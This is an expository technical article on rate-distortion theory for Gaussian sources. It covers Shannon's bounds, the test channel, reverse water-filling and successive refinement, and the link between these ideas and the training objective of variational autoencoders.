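# Rate-distortion theory for Gaussian sources and the compression view of variational autoencoders

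## Sources, bits, distortion and variational autoencoders

Rate-distortion theory is the study of lossy compression, which stores or sends data in fewer bits than an exact copy would need, at the expense of some error. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, set out its basic ideas in 1948. Its central object is a curve that gives the fewest bits that can describe the data for each amount of error allowed. The variational autoencoder, or VAE, was introduced in machine learning in 2013. It consists of two neural networks, one that turns a data item, such as an image, into a usually short list of numbers, and another that turns the list back into an approximation of the item. Training minimises the sum of two quantities that closely resemble the bits and the error of Shannon's curve. The extent of the resemblance can be worked out exactly for Gaussian data, but the answer is messier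 for photographs.

### Measuring information and error

A *source* is the probability distribution that generates the data. For a source with separate outcomes, such as a coin, Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measured uncertainty by the *entropy*

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural (1 nat ≈ 1.44 bits). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits. Shannon showed that for a long message of N symbols, nearly all the probability falls on about 2^(NH) sequences of roughly equal likelihood, so about NH bits are enough to number them. A thousand tosses of the biased coin therefore fit into about 470 bits, with almost no risk of error.

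For a continuous quantity, such as a voltage, an integral over the probability density replaces the sum. The result is the *differential entropy*

h(X) = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx.

A value spread evenly over an interval of width 8 has a differential entropy of 3 bits, and one spread evenly over an interval of width ½ has −1 bit. These are not counts of binary digits, because an exact real number would take infinitely many. Differential entropy also depends on the units, so switching from metres to centimetres adds log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Shannon pointed out that the difference between two differential entropies does not depend on the units, since a change of units shifts both by the same amount, and that rates of information depend only on such differences.

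The continuous distribution that matters most here is the Gaussian, or normal, distribution. Its density, for mean μ and variance σ², is

p(x) = (1/√(2πσ²)) exp(−(x − μ)²/(2σ²)).

About 68% of draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 land between −1 and 1. A Gaussian with variance σ² has a differential entropy of ½ log₂(2πeσ²) bits, which is 2.05 bits when the variance is 1. Shannon proved that no other density with the same variance has a higher differential entropy.

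*Distortion* is the expected error between the data X and the reconstruction X̂, under a chosen measure of error. The usual measure is the *mean squared error*, E[(X − X̂)²], where E is the average over the source. If 2 and 5 are reconstructed as 3 and 5, the squared errors are 1 and 0, and their mean is 0.5. In the textbook chapter *Rate Distortion Theory*, Cover and Thomas (1991) attribute the measure's popularity to its simplicity and its link with least-squares prediction. They also warn that it can be a poor guide to human perception. For example, a speech recording shifted slightly in time sounds the same but has a large squared error against the original.

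Two more quantities compare distributions. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of q from p is the average, over draws from q, of a log ratio:

KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))].

The KL divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to encode data from q with a code designed for p. A code designed for a fair coin uses 1 bit per toss. The biased coin above needs only 0.47 bits, so the KL divergence is 0.53 bits. Swapping the two coins gives 0.74 bits, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match.

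The *mutual information* between X and Y is the amount by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = E_x[KL(p(y|x)‖p(y))].

Here H(X|Y) is the average entropy of X that remains once Y is known. For continuous variables, h replaces H, and the dependence on units cancels. Suppose X is a fair coin toss and Y is a report of the result that is wrong 11% of the time. Knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X from 1 bit to 0.5, so the report carries half a bit of information. A report that was always correct would carry 1 bit, and one unrelated to the toss would carry none.

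### The rate-distortion function

The *rate* is the amount of information kept about the data. The *rate-distortion function* is the least mutual information between data and reconstruction that keeps the expected distortion at or below D:

R(D) = min I(X;X̂), over all p(x̂|x) with E[d(X,X̂)] ≤ D,

where d(x, x̂) is the error from reconstructing x as x̂. The source stays fixed. What varies in the minimisation is p(x̂|x), a rule that gives, for each data value, the probabilities of the possible reconstructions. The rule that attains the minimum is the *test channel*. It is a noisy map, which may seem an odd thing to find in a theory of compression, and nothing in the definition mentions codes or files at all.

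Shannon's lossy coding theorem makes the connection. A code of rate R for blocks of n values consists of an encoder, which maps each block to one of 2^(nR) index numbers, and a decoder, which maps each index back to a block of reconstructed values. Sending the index takes nR bits, or R bits per value. The theorem, for independent draws from one source, has two halves:

- Any code whose expected distortion is at most D has a rate of at least R(D).
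- For any rate above R(D), there are codes with long enough blocks whose distortion comes as close to D as one likes.

Shannon stated a version of this in 1948 and, according to Cover and Thomas, gave the first proof of a rate-distortion theorem in 1959. Their own proof covers sources with finitely many outcomes and a bounded error measure. They note that it extends to well-behaved continuous sources and to unbounded measures such as squared error.

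Suppose we have half a bit to encode each toss of a fair coin, the reconstruction must be heads or tails, and distortion is the fraction of tosses that come out wrong. Sending every other toss and guessing the rest gets 25% of the tosses wrong on average. For this source, R(D) is 1 minus the entropy in bits of a coin with probability D of heads, and it equals half a bit when D is about 0.11. By the theorem, there are codes that use half a bit per toss and get only about 11% wrong.

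The gain comes from coding many tosses together, even though the tosses are independent. The same holds for Gaussian values. With 1 bit for a single value, the best method is to send its sign and reconstruct it as plus or minus 0.80σ, which gives a mean squared error of 0.36σ². Coding long blocks at 1 bit per value can approach 0.25σ². Cover and Thomas explain the gap geometrically, since coding each value separately divides the space of blocks into rectangular cells, which fill it inefficiently. *One-shot coding*, which compresses each data item by itself, generally needs a higher rate than R(D) for similar reasons.

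The second half of the theorem is an existence proof and gives no practical method. Cover and Thomas draw the list of reconstructions at random, show that such lists do well on average, and conclude that at least one good list exists. At 1 bit per value and blocks of 100 values, the list has 2^100 entries.

### A price for error

Minimising under a constraint is awkward, and the standard remedy is Lagrange's method, which replaces the limit on error with a price. Pick a positive number κ (many texts write λ) and minimise

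I(X;X̂) + κ · E[d(X,X̂)].

The number κ is the most bits we would use to reduce the error by one unit, so we prefer the scheme with the lower total of bits plus κ times the error. For example, one scheme might use 3 bits for an error of 0.1 and another 1 bit for an error of 0.5. At κ = 2 the totals are 3.2 and 2.0, so the second scheme is better. At κ = 10 they are 4 and 6, so the first is better.

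This works because R(D) is convex, falling ever more slowly as D grows. Choosing at random between two noisy maps averages their distortions, and the mutual information of the mixture is at most the average of theirs, so the curve never lies above the straight line between two of its points. Each κ gives the point where the curve has slope −κ, and increasing κ traces the whole curve, from no bits and a large error to many bits and a small one.

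Shannon also formulated this version in 1948, but he doubted its usefulness because the formal solutions were hard to evaluate. He knew of only a few very simple cases in which anyone had calculated the rate. One was Gaussian data under squared error, for which the rate has a short closed formula.

### How a variational autoencoder works

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, started from a different problem, fitting a probability model to a large dataset. Their model generates each data item x by first drawing a hidden variable z, the *latent*, from a distribution p(z), the *prior*, and then drawing x from a distribution p(x|z) that depends on z. Only x is observed. Fitting the model requires knowing which values of z could plausibly have produced a given x. The exact answer is the distribution p(z|x), but it is infeasible to compute when p(x|z) is a neural network,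 so Kingma and Welling trained a second network to approximate it.

In the common Gaussian version, one data item passes through a VAE as follows.

1. The *encoder* network takes x and outputs two numbers for each latent dimension, a mean m and a variance v. Together they define a Gaussian distribution q(z|x) over latent values.
2. The program samples a latent from that distribution by drawing a standard normal number ε and computing z = m + √v · ε. With m = 1, v = 0.25 and a draw of ε = 0.6, the latent is 1.3.
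3. The *decoder* network takes z and outputs the parameters of p(x|z). For real-valued data this is typically a Gaussian centred on the reconstruction, and its variance, the *decoder variance* s², is either a set constant or something the model learns. For black-and-white pixels the decoder outputs a probability for each pixel.
4. The loss compares the reconstruction with x, and compares q(z|x) with the prior. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights of both networks.

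Step 4 depends on the formula in step 2. All the randomness is in ε, which does not depend on any weights, so z is a smooth function of m and v, and gradients can flow back through it to the encoder. Kingma and Welling found that one sample of z per data item was enough if they processed the data in batches of about 100.

The original VAE has a fixed prior, a standard normal distribution in every latent dimension. Other designs learn the prior along with the networks, as Yang and Mandt (2021) do in *Towards Empirical Sandwich Bounds on the Rate-Distortion Function* to estimate R(D) from samples. Both kinds of VAE can generate new data by drawing z from the prior and running only the decoder.

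### The training objective

Ideally one would choose the weights to make the data as probable as possible, that is, to maximise log p(x) averaged over the data. But p(x) is an integral over every possible z, and with a neural network inside there is no practical way to compute it. Training therefore maximises a lower bound on it. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, derive the bound in a few lines. By the definition of conditional probability, p(x) = p(x,z)/p(z|x) for any z. Take logarithms, average over z drawn from the encoder's distribution q(z|x), and multiply and divide by q(z|x) inside the logarithm:

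log p(x) = E_q[log(p(x,z)/q(z|x))] + E_q[log(q(z|x)/p(z|x))].

The last term is the KL divergence of the encoder's distribution from the true p(z|x). It cannot be negative, so the term before it is at most log p(x). Statisticians call log p(x) the evidence, hence the name *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO. Writing p(x,z) as p(x|z)p(z) splits the bound in two:

ELBO = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x)‖p(z)).

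The first part is the *reconstruction term*, which is high when the decoder gives the original x a high probability. The second is the *KL term*, which measures how far the encoder's distribution for this x is from the prior. The training loss is the negative of the ELBO, averaged over the data. Lowering this loss tends to improve the model of the data and bring q(z|x) closer to the true p(z|x), because the gap between the ELBO and log p(x) equals the KL divergence between those two distributions.

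With a Gaussian encoder and a standard normal prior, the KL term is ½(m² + v − 1 − ln v) nats for each latent dimension. For the example above, with m = 1 and v = 0.25, it is 0.82 nats, or 1.18 bits. It is zero when m = 0 and v = 1, because the encoder's output distribution is then the same as the prior. If that happens for every x, the latent is pure noise and gives the decoder no information about the data.

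Rate-distortion theory and variational autoencoders are connected because both minimise an information term plus an error term. Shannon's sum is mutual information plus κ times the expected error. The VAE's loss is a KL term plus a reconstruction term, which for a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance is squared error, rescaled and shifted by a constant. Kingma and Welling noticed some of this connection in 2013, when they described the latent as a code and named the encoder and decoder accordingly. Yang and Mandt credit two groups, both publishing in 2017, with first showing that a VAE of a particular type can be trained to compress data. A recent textbook by Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, treats compression as the common principle behind nearly all methods for learning distributions and representations. Shannon's minimum, however,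 runs over every possible noisy map, for a source whose distribution is known. A VAE searches only the maps that its two networks can express, learns from a finite sample, and measures information against a prior that may fit the latents badly, so its training can stop well short of the rate-distortion curve.

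## The Gaussian rate-distortion function and its derivation

For independent draws from a Gaussian with variance σ², with squared error as the distortion, the rate-distortion function is

R(D) = ½ log(σ²/D) when 0 < D ≤ σ², and R(D) = 0 when D > σ².

With σ² = 1, a mean squared error of 0.25 takes 1 bit per value and an error of 0.01 takes 3.32 bits. An error of 1 takes no bits, because a decoder that always outputs the mean achieves it. The rate depends only on the ratio σ²/D, so changing units doesn't affect it. Going from metres to centimetres, for example, multiplies both σ² and D by 10,000.

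Shannon proved in 1948 that white noise with power Q and bandwidth W has a rate of W log(Q/N) when the reconstruction may have a mean squared error of N. Such a signal is equivalent to 2W independent values per second, so each value needs ½ log(Q/N), which is the formula above with Q for σ² and N for D. His argument took a few lines, and the textbook proof still uses the same idea. One first proves that no noisy map from data to reconstruction can have a lower rate within the allowed error, and then finds a map with exactly this rate.

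### Why no map can do better

Take any rule p(x̂|x) whose expected squared error is at most D, and write Δ for the error X − X̂. Mutual information is the entropy of X less the entropy that remains once X̂ is known. For a known X̂, subtracting it from X only shifts the distribution, and a shift leaves differential entropy unchanged, so Δ can take the place of X in the second term:

I(X;X̂) = h(X) − h(Δ|X̂).

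Then the conditioning on X̂ goes. Extra knowledge never raises the average uncertainty, so h(Δ) is at least as large as h(Δ|X̂), and subtracting a larger number leaves a smaller one. The error also has a mean square of at most D, and no variable with that mean square has a higher entropy than a Gaussian, so h(Δ) is at most ½ log(2πeD). For a Gaussian source h(X) is ½ log(2πeσ²). In the difference the factors 2πe cancel, which leaves

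I(X;X̂) ≥ ½ log(σ²/D).

The derivation relies mainly on the fact that a Gaussian has the largest differential entropy h of any density with the same variance. To prove this, let p be any density with mean 0 and variance v, and let g be the Gaussian with the same mean and variance. The KL divergence of p from g is −h(p) − E_p[log g(x)], which cannot be negative. Since log g(x) is a constant minus a multiple of x², its average depends only on the variance, so it is the same under p as under g, namely −h(g). The divergence is therefore h(g) − h(p), which gives h(p) ≤ h(g).

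The argument depends on the source being Gaussian only where ½ log(2πeσ²) replaces h(X). For any other source, the same steps give a lower bound with that source's own entropy in place of ½ log(2πeσ²).

### The noisy map that reaches the bound

Weissman (2018), in *Strongly Typical Sequences and Rate Distortion 2*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, asks when the inequalities become equalities. Dropping the conditioning loses nothing if the error is independent of the reconstruction. Using the Gaussian entropy loses nothing if the error is itself Gaussian with variance D. Both conditions hold if

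X = X̂ + N,

where N is Gaussian with variance D, and X̂ is an independent Gaussian with variance σ² − D. Independent variances add up, so X comes out with variance σ², as it should. For σ² = 1 and D = 0.25, the reconstruction has variance 0.75 and the error 0.25.

Shannon's Lagrange equation leads to the same map without any guessing. Recall the sum to minimise, mutual information plus κ times the expected error. For a distortion that depends only on the difference x − x̂, its formal solution has the probability of x, given the reconstruction x̂, falling off exponentially with the error:

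p(x|x̂) = α exp(−κ(x − x̂)²), with α a constant.

This is a Gaussian centred on x̂ with variance 1/(2κ). The multiplier κ, in nats per unit of error, therefore determines the remaining error, D = 1/(2κ). Differentiating the formula for R(D) confirms this, since dR/dD = −1/(2D) = −κ.

Written as X = X̂ + N, the map runs backwards. It starts from the reconstruction and produces the data value, whereas an encoder starts from a data value. To turn it round, look for the straight line that best predicts X̂ from X. Their covariance is σ² − D, because N is independent of X̂. Dividing by the variance of X gives the slope a = 1 − D/σ². The prediction accounts for a²σ² of the variance of X̂, which leaves (σ² − D) − a²σ² = aD. Between jointly Gaussian variables, this leftover part is independent of X. The forward form of the test channel is therefore

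X̂ = aX + W, with a = 1 − D/σ² and W an independent Gaussian of variance aD.

At σ² = 1 and D = 0.25, a is 0.75 and W has variance 0.1875. A data value of 2 gives a reconstruction centred on 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.43. The expected squared error is 0.25, of which (1 − a)²σ² = 0.0625 comes from the shrinking and 0.1875 from the noise.

The shrinking may look like a mistake, since it moves every reconstruction towards zero. But suppose the map simply added noise of variance 0.25 to X and left the result alone. The error would still be 0.25, while the mutual information would be ½ log₂(1.25/0.25) = 1.16 bits instead of 1. Zamir, Kochman and Erez, in *Achieving the Gaussian Rate-Distortion Function by Prediction*, write the optimal map in a form that makes the saving easier to follow:

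X̂ = α(αX + N), with α = √(1 − D/σ²) and N of variance D.

The encoder side shrinks X by a factor α before the noise is added, which weakens the signal relative to the noise and so lowers the rate. The decoder side multiplies the noisy value by α again to get the least-squares estimate of X. With D = 0.25 and x = 2, the first step gives 1.73. If the noise is 0.4, the noisy value is 2.13 and the reconstruction is 1.85.

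When D is close to σ², a is close to 0 and the output carries almost no information about X. When D is close to 0, a is close to 1 and the noise almost vanishes. The encoder of a VAE also outputs a scaled mean plus Gaussian noise, and for Gaussian data a VAE with linear networks can implement this map exactly.

### Six decibels per bit

Solving the formula for the distortion gives

D(R) = σ² · 2^(−2R).

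Each additional bit per value divides the mean squared error by 4. With σ² = 1, the error is 1 at zero bits, 0.25 at one, 0.0625 at two and 0.0156 at three. Half a bit per value, which only makes sense for a block of values, halves the error.

Engineers usually express the signal-to-noise ratio σ²/D in decibels, as 10 log₁₀(σ²/D). Each additional bit per sample multiplies the ratio by 4, which adds 6.02 dB and gives the "6 dB per bit" rule. In an exercise from TU Berlin's *Gaussian Rate-Distortion and Reverse Waterfilling*, a speech signal modelled as Gaussian needs 3.32 bits per sample for a ratio of 20 dB, 6.64 for 40 dB and 9.97 for 60 dB. The same text incorrectly states that each bit halves the distortion. Each bit halves the root-mean-square error, which reduces the mean squared error D to a quarter.

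The rule holds at every rate for a Gaussian source. Gray and Neuhoff point out in their survey *Quantization* that this is unusual. For other sources, the same exponential decay generally appears only at high rates.

Each bit removes a fixed fraction of the error, so the same absolute reduction takes more bits when the error is smaller. Lowering D from 0.25 to 0.24 takes 0.02 nats, or about 2 nats per unit of error. Lowering it from 0.010 to 0.009 takes 0.053 nats, or about 53 nats per unit. These per-unit figures are close to the magnitude of the slope, 1/(2D), which is 2 at D = 0.25 and 50 at D = 0.010.

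### Covering a large sphere with small balls

The formula also has a geometrical reading, which Weissman works out in full. Treat n independent draws as one point in n-dimensional space. The average of their squares is close to σ² when n is large, so the point lies close to the surface of a sphere with radius √(nσ²). A reconstruction is another point, and it is good enough for every data point within a distance √(nD) of it. The codebook must therefore cover the large ball with small balls of radius √(nD). Volume in n dimensions grows with the n-th power of the radius, so the number of small balls is at least

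(√(nσ²)/√(nD))^n = (σ²/D)^(n/2).

Taking the logarithm and dividing by n gives ½ log(σ²/D), the rate-distortion function. In two or three dimensions the small balls overlap substantially, so the volume count underestimates how many are needed. In high dimensions an efficient covering exists, and the overlap no longer affects the rate.

The optimal X̂ has variance σ² − D, so the centres of the small balls lie near a sphere of radius √(n(σ² − D)), which is smaller than the large sphere. In 1948 Shannon used random points in a sphere of this radius to derive an upper bound that holds for any source of the same power. The data point, its reconstruction and the origin form a right-angled triangle, since the error is uncorrelated with the reconstruction and the variances satisfy σ² = (σ² − D) + D. At one bit per value the error side is half as long as the hypotenuse, so the angle at the origin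 is 30 degrees.

A randomly placed reconstruction is close enough to a given data point if its direction lies within about 30 degrees of the point's direction. The chance of this is 1 in 6 in two dimensions and 1 in 15 in three, and each further dimension multiplies the chance by a factor that approaches one half. In n dimensions, it therefore takes roughly 2^n random reconstructions before one is likely to be close enough. Identifying one of 2^n reconstructions takes n bits, or 1 bit per value.

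A single value coded alone cannot benefit from this. When σ² = 1, the best one-bit code sends only the sign and reconstructs the value as ±√(2/π). Its error is the original variance minus the variance of the reconstruction, 1 − 2/π = 0.363, which is 1.62 dB above the limit of 0.25. By the formula, an error of 0.363 should require only 0.73 bits, so the sign code uses 0.27 bits more than necessary.

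The limit itself refers to blocks of unlimited length. For blocks of finite length, Taşçı and Kostina (2026), in *Dispersion of Gaussian Sources with Memory*, study the smallest rate at which a code for n values exceeds the distortion D with probability at most ε. The rate is approximately

R(D) + √(V/n) · Q⁻¹(ε).

Q⁻¹(ε) is the level that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ε, and V, the *dispersion*, measures how much the number of bits needed varies from block to block. Earlier work had established the formula for independent draws, and Taşçı and Kostina extend it to Gaussian sources in which neighbouring values depend on one another. For independent Gaussian draws, V is ½ in squared nats for any σ² and any D below σ². With ε at 1%, the extra rate is about 0.24 bits per value for blocks of 100, 0.075 for blocks of 1,000 and 0.024 for blocks of 10,000.

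Coding finite blocks takes extra rate because they lie only approximately on the sphere of squared radius nσ², and a code that has to work for 99% of blocks must also cover those that lie farther out than usual. The average square varies less in blocks with more samples, so the extra rate shrinks, but reducing it tenfold takes blocks with a hundred times as many samples.

### Correlated values and reverse water-filling

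Real data items have many components, which usually depend on each other, like neighbouring pixels in a photograph. Suppose an item is a Gaussian vector with mean zero. Its *covariance matrix* is the table of variances and covariances of its components. The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions along which the data vary without correlation, and each eigenvalue λ_i is the variance along its direction.

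For example, if two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, projecting them onto the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix gives their sum and difference, each divided by √2. These scaled values have variances 1.9 and 0.1.

Rotating the vector onto the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix preserves the squared error, because rotations preserve distances, and the mutual information, because rotations are reversible. The rotated components are uncorrelated, and because the vector is Gaussian, they are also independent. The problem is now to describe independent Gaussians with variances λ_1, …, λ_m so that their squared errors add up to at most D, where D now stands for the total over the components.

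Cover and Thomas then show that each component can have its own test channel. By the chain rule and the fact that conditioning never increases entropy, the mutual information between the two vectors is at least the sum of the mutual informations of the separate components. With separate test channels, it equals that sum. A code still has to gather long blocks of data items to gain the advantage of coding many values together, but it can process the first components of all the items as one block, the second components as another, and so on.

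What remains is to divide the error. Let D_i be the error left in component i. In nats, the task is to minimise

Σ ½ ln(λ_i/D_i), with Σ D_i = D and D_i ≤ λ_i.

The limit D_i ≤ λ_i is needed because a component whose reconstruction is always zero already has an error of only λ_i, and accepting more error than that would save no bits. Add the price κ times the total error and differentiate with respect to D_i:

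−1/(2D_i) + κ = 0, so D_i = 1/(2κ).

The right-hand side does not depend on i, so every component that receives any bits ends up with the same error. Call this common value θ, the *water level*. A component with λ_i below θ cannot have an error of θ. For such a component, the derivative at D_i = λ_i is still negative, which means that the sum would fall further if D_i could grow. The best choice is then the largest error allowed, D_i = λ_i, with no bits spent. Mathematicians call this treatment of limits the Kuhn–Tucker conditions. The full solution is

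R = Σ max(0, ½ log(λ_i/θ)) and D = Σ min(θ, λ_i),

with θ chosen so that the errors add up to D.

The name *reverse water-filling* comes from the related problem of sending data over several noisy channels with limited power. The best way to divide the power resembles pouring water over an uneven floor whose height is the noise, so the quietest channels get the most. In the rate-distortion problem, each eigenvalue can be drawn as a bar, with a horizontal line at height θ. The part of each bar below the line is error, and the code describes only the components whose bars rise above it.

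If θ is 0.1 for the two pixels, the difference gets no bits and the sum gets ½ log₂(19) = 2.12 bits. The total error is 0.2, or 0.1 per pixel. Coding each pixel separately to the same error would take 1.66 bits per pixel, or 3.32 in total, so using the correlation saves 1.2 bits.

The slope of the curve has a simple form. Suppose k components lie above the water level. Raising θ by a small amount raises the total error by k times that amount, while the rate changes by −k/(2θ) times the amount. The factor k cancels:

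dR/dD = −1/(2θ), in nats.

In bits the slope is −0.72/θ. κ and the water level θ describe the same point on the curve, linked by κ = 1/(2θ). For a single variable, θ equals D, which gives the slope −1/(2D) found earlier. Since k drops out, the slope does not jump when a component crosses the water level. θ is also easier to work with than D, because κ determines θ directly and each component can then be handled separately, whereas a given total D requires a search for the right θ.

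### An example with three components

Take variances λ = (8, 2, 0.25) and a water level of θ = 0.5.

- The component with variance 8 gets ½ log₂(8/0.5) = 2 bits and keeps an error of 0.5.
- The component with variance 2 gets ½ log₂(2/0.5) = 1 bit and also keeps an error of 0.5.
- The component with variance 0.25 lies below the level, so it gets no bits and keeps its whole variance as error.

Three bits bring the total error from 10.25 down to 1.25. Other ways to spend the same three bits do worse, as this comparison shows:

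| Bits per component | Error per component | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 2.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 1, 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.125 | 1.625 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 0.125, 2, 0.25 | 2.375 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2, 0.5, 0.0625 | 2.56 |

An equal split is the worst in the list, worse even than giving all three bits to the largest component. The bit given to the component with variance 0.25 reduces the error by only 0.19, whereas a second bit for the component with variance 8 would reduce it by 1.5.

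At θ = 0.5 the slope is −1 nat per unit of error. Lowering the level slightly, to 0.495, brings the total error down by 0.01 and raises the rate by 0.01 nats, as it should. Over a wider range the solution changes as follows:

| Water level θ | Bits per component | Total bits | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 10.25 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 4.25 |
| 0.5 | 2, 1, 0 | 3 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 2.5, 1.5, 0 | 4 | 0.75 |
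| 0.125 | 3, 2, 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.375 |

Between θ = 8 and θ = 2, only the largest component receives bits. The second starts receiving bits at θ = 2 and the third at θ = 0.25. Below θ = 0.25, all three components have equal errors, and halving θ adds half a bit to each.

The test channel also acts on each component separately. The shrinking factor 1 − θ/λ_i is 0.9375 for the component with variance 8, 0.75 for the one with variance 2, and zero for the smallest, whose reconstruction is therefore always the mean. The reconstructed components have variances 7.5, 1.5 and 0, which sum to 9. The source variances sum to 10.25, and the difference of 1.25 is the distortion.

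### Signals that extend over time

A sound recording has no natural length, and its neighbouring samples depend on each other. If the process is *stationary*, meaning that its statistics do not change over time, a block of n successive samples is a correlated Gaussian vector, and reverse water-filling applies to the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix. As the block gets longer, the eigenvectors come to resemble sine waves, and the eigenvalues approach the values of the *power spectrum* S(f), which gives the strength of the process at each frequency f. Sums turn into integrals over frequency, here in cycles per sample:

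R = ∫ max(0, ½ log(S(f)/θ)) df and D = ∫ min(θ, S(f)) df, from f = −½ to ½.

R and D are again averages per sample. Frequencies at which the spectrum lies below θ get no bits. Suppose a process has variance 1 and a spectrum that equals 2 over half of the frequency range and 0 over the rest. An error of 0.25 then requires θ = 0.5, and the rate is half of ½ log₂(2/0.5), which is 0.5 bits. White noise with the same variance needs 1 bit, since its spectrum is flat over the whole range. The lecture slides *Differential entropy* plot both kinds of source, and the band-limited one needs fewer bits at every level of error.

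Zamir and colleagues also interpret the same formula in terms of prediction. If D lies below the lowest point of the spectrum, no frequency is left out, and the rate is ½ log(P/D), where P is the variance of the error in predicting each sample from all the earlier ones. For example, suppose each sample has variance 1 and equals 0.9 times the previous one plus independent noise. The prediction error then has variance 0.19, and the lowest point of the spectrum is about 0.053. At D = 0.05, the rate is ½ log₂(0.19/0.05) = 0.96 bits per sample, compared with 2.16 for independent samples of the same variance.

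Kim and Berger showed that a coder does not reach the rate-distortion limit if it computes prediction errors from the clean signal and compresses those. Zamir and colleagues later proved that a predictive coder can reach the limit at every distortion if it predicts from the noisy reconstructions and has suitable filters before and after the loop. Their proof assumes that the predictor has access to the infinite past, and replacing the noise in the loop with real quantization requires a code that acts on many signals at once.

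Taşçı and Kostina attribute the spectral formula to Kolmogorov's 1956 paper, *On the Shannon Theory of Information Transmission in the Case of Continuous Signals*, while a 2018 article in *IEEE Signal Processing Magazine* credits both Pinsker and Kolmogorov. Kolmogorov called the minimum of mutual information ε-entropy. Gray and Neuhoff note that his article brought the work of several Russian theorists into the English literature.

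The formulas were known for some time before the coding theorems were proved. By Taşçı and Kostina's account, Shannon's 1959 proof covered discrete sources with independent draws, and he only sketched some ideas for continuous sources with memory. Gallager later proved that codes can reach Kolmogorov's formula for stationary Gaussian processes. Toby Berger's 1971 textbook *Rate Distortion Theory* covered the subject at length, and according to *Waterfilling Theorems in the Time-Frequency Plane for the Heat Channel and a Related Source* (2014), Berger gave the parametric form, in which θ determines both R and D, for a broad class of stationary processes. Berger and Robert Gray extended the results to processes whose variance keeps growing, such as a random walk.

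Practical codecs follow roughly the same procedure. They transform the signal into frequency components and quantize each one separately, using more bits where the signal is stronger. Zamir and colleagues report that such schemes come close to the rate-distortion function for stationary Gaussian sources.

### Describing a Gaussian in stages

Suppose a sender describes a block at one bit per value, giving the receiver a reconstruction with an error of 0.25σ², and later sends one more bit per value. Equitz and Cover (1991), in *Successive Refinement of Information*, call a source *successively refinable* if, for every pair of distortions, two messages like these can together do as well as a single description at the total rate, which is two bits per value in this example.

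For a Gaussian under squared error, the answer follows from the test channel. After the first description, with distortion D₁, the remaining error is Gaussian with variance D₁ and independent of the reconstruction. It is simply a new Gaussian source. Describing it to within D₂ costs ½ log(D₁/D₂), and the total is

½ log(σ²/D₁) + ½ log(D₁/D₂) = ½ log(σ²/D₂),

the same as the cost of going straight to D₂. With σ² = 1, the coarse reconstruction has variance 0.75. An independent correction of variance 0.1875 turns it into the fine one, and an error of variance 0.0625 separates that from the data. The three variances add up to 1.

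Equitz and Cover showed that, for any source and any error measure, refinement from D₁ to D₂ without loss is possible if and only if the two optimal test channels can be combined so that the coarse reconstruction, the fine reconstruction and the data form a Markov chain. This means the coarse reconstruction adds no information about the data once the fine one is known. The sum of independent Gaussians above has this structure, since the data equal the fine reconstruction plus noise that does not depend on the coarse one.

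The condition can fail even for simple sources. In one of Equitz and Cover's examples, the source takes the values 1, 2 and 3, the probability of 2 is below about 17%, and the distortion is the absolute difference. At some distortion levels, the optimal coarse description uses all three values, while the optimal fine one uses only 1 and 3. The fine description then has too few states to produce a coarse one of the required kind.

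Even for a Gaussian, the property depends on long blocks, because a quantizer for a single value cannot be refined indefinitely without loss. The best four-level quantizer splits each half of the best two-level one, so a second bit refines the first without loss. But the four-level quantizer has thresholds at 0 and about ±0.98 standard deviations, while the best eight-level one has them at 0 and about ±0.50, ±1.05 and ±1.75, so their cells do not nest. To use three bits optimally, the sender must know from the start that three bits will be available.

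Refinement in stages also reduces the computation needed to encode long blocks. The encoder searches a list of 2^(nR₁) coarse reconstructions for the closest one, and then a list of 2^(n(R₂ − R₁)) corrections. For blocks of n = 20 values and one bit per value in each stage, the two searches take about 2.1 million comparisons in total, while a single search at two bits per value would take 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion.

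Correlated Gaussians also have this property because their components do. Lowering the water level in the three-component example from 0.5 to 0.125 adds 1, 1 and 0.5 bits to the respective components. No component needs fewer bits than before, so the three-bit description can serve unchanged as the first part of the 5.5-bit one.

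## What the formula allows any bottleneck to do

When an autoencoder's decoder receives only the code Z of a data item X, the code is a *bottleneck*, and the amount of information in it limits how small the error of the reconstruction X̂ can be.

### A floor under the error

The floor follows from the *data processing inequality*, which holds that X̂ cannot carry more information about X than Z does. To prove it, split the information that Z and X̂ jointly carry about X in two ways:

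I(X;Z,X̂) = I(X;Z) + I(X;X̂|Z) = I(X;X̂) + I(X;Z|X̂).

The decoder computes X̂ from Z alone, perhaps with independent random noise, so X̂ adds no information about X once Z is known, and I(X;X̂|Z) = 0. Since I(X;Z|X̂) cannot be negative, the chain rule gives I(X;X̂) ≤ I(X;Z).

Now suppose that Z carries at most C bits about X and that the expected error is D. Since R(D) is the least mutual information of any map with that error,

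R(D) ≤ I(X;X̂) ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ C.

For a Gaussian value this means D ≥ σ² · 2^(−2C), and for a correlated Gaussian vector the minimum error is the reverse water-filling error at a total rate of C. These bounds hold for any networks, however deep, so with 1 bit per value no autoencoder can bring the expected error on independent Gaussian values below 0.25σ². A lecture from the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) uses the same argument in statistics to bound how accurately any estimator can recover an unknown quantity from noisy measurements.

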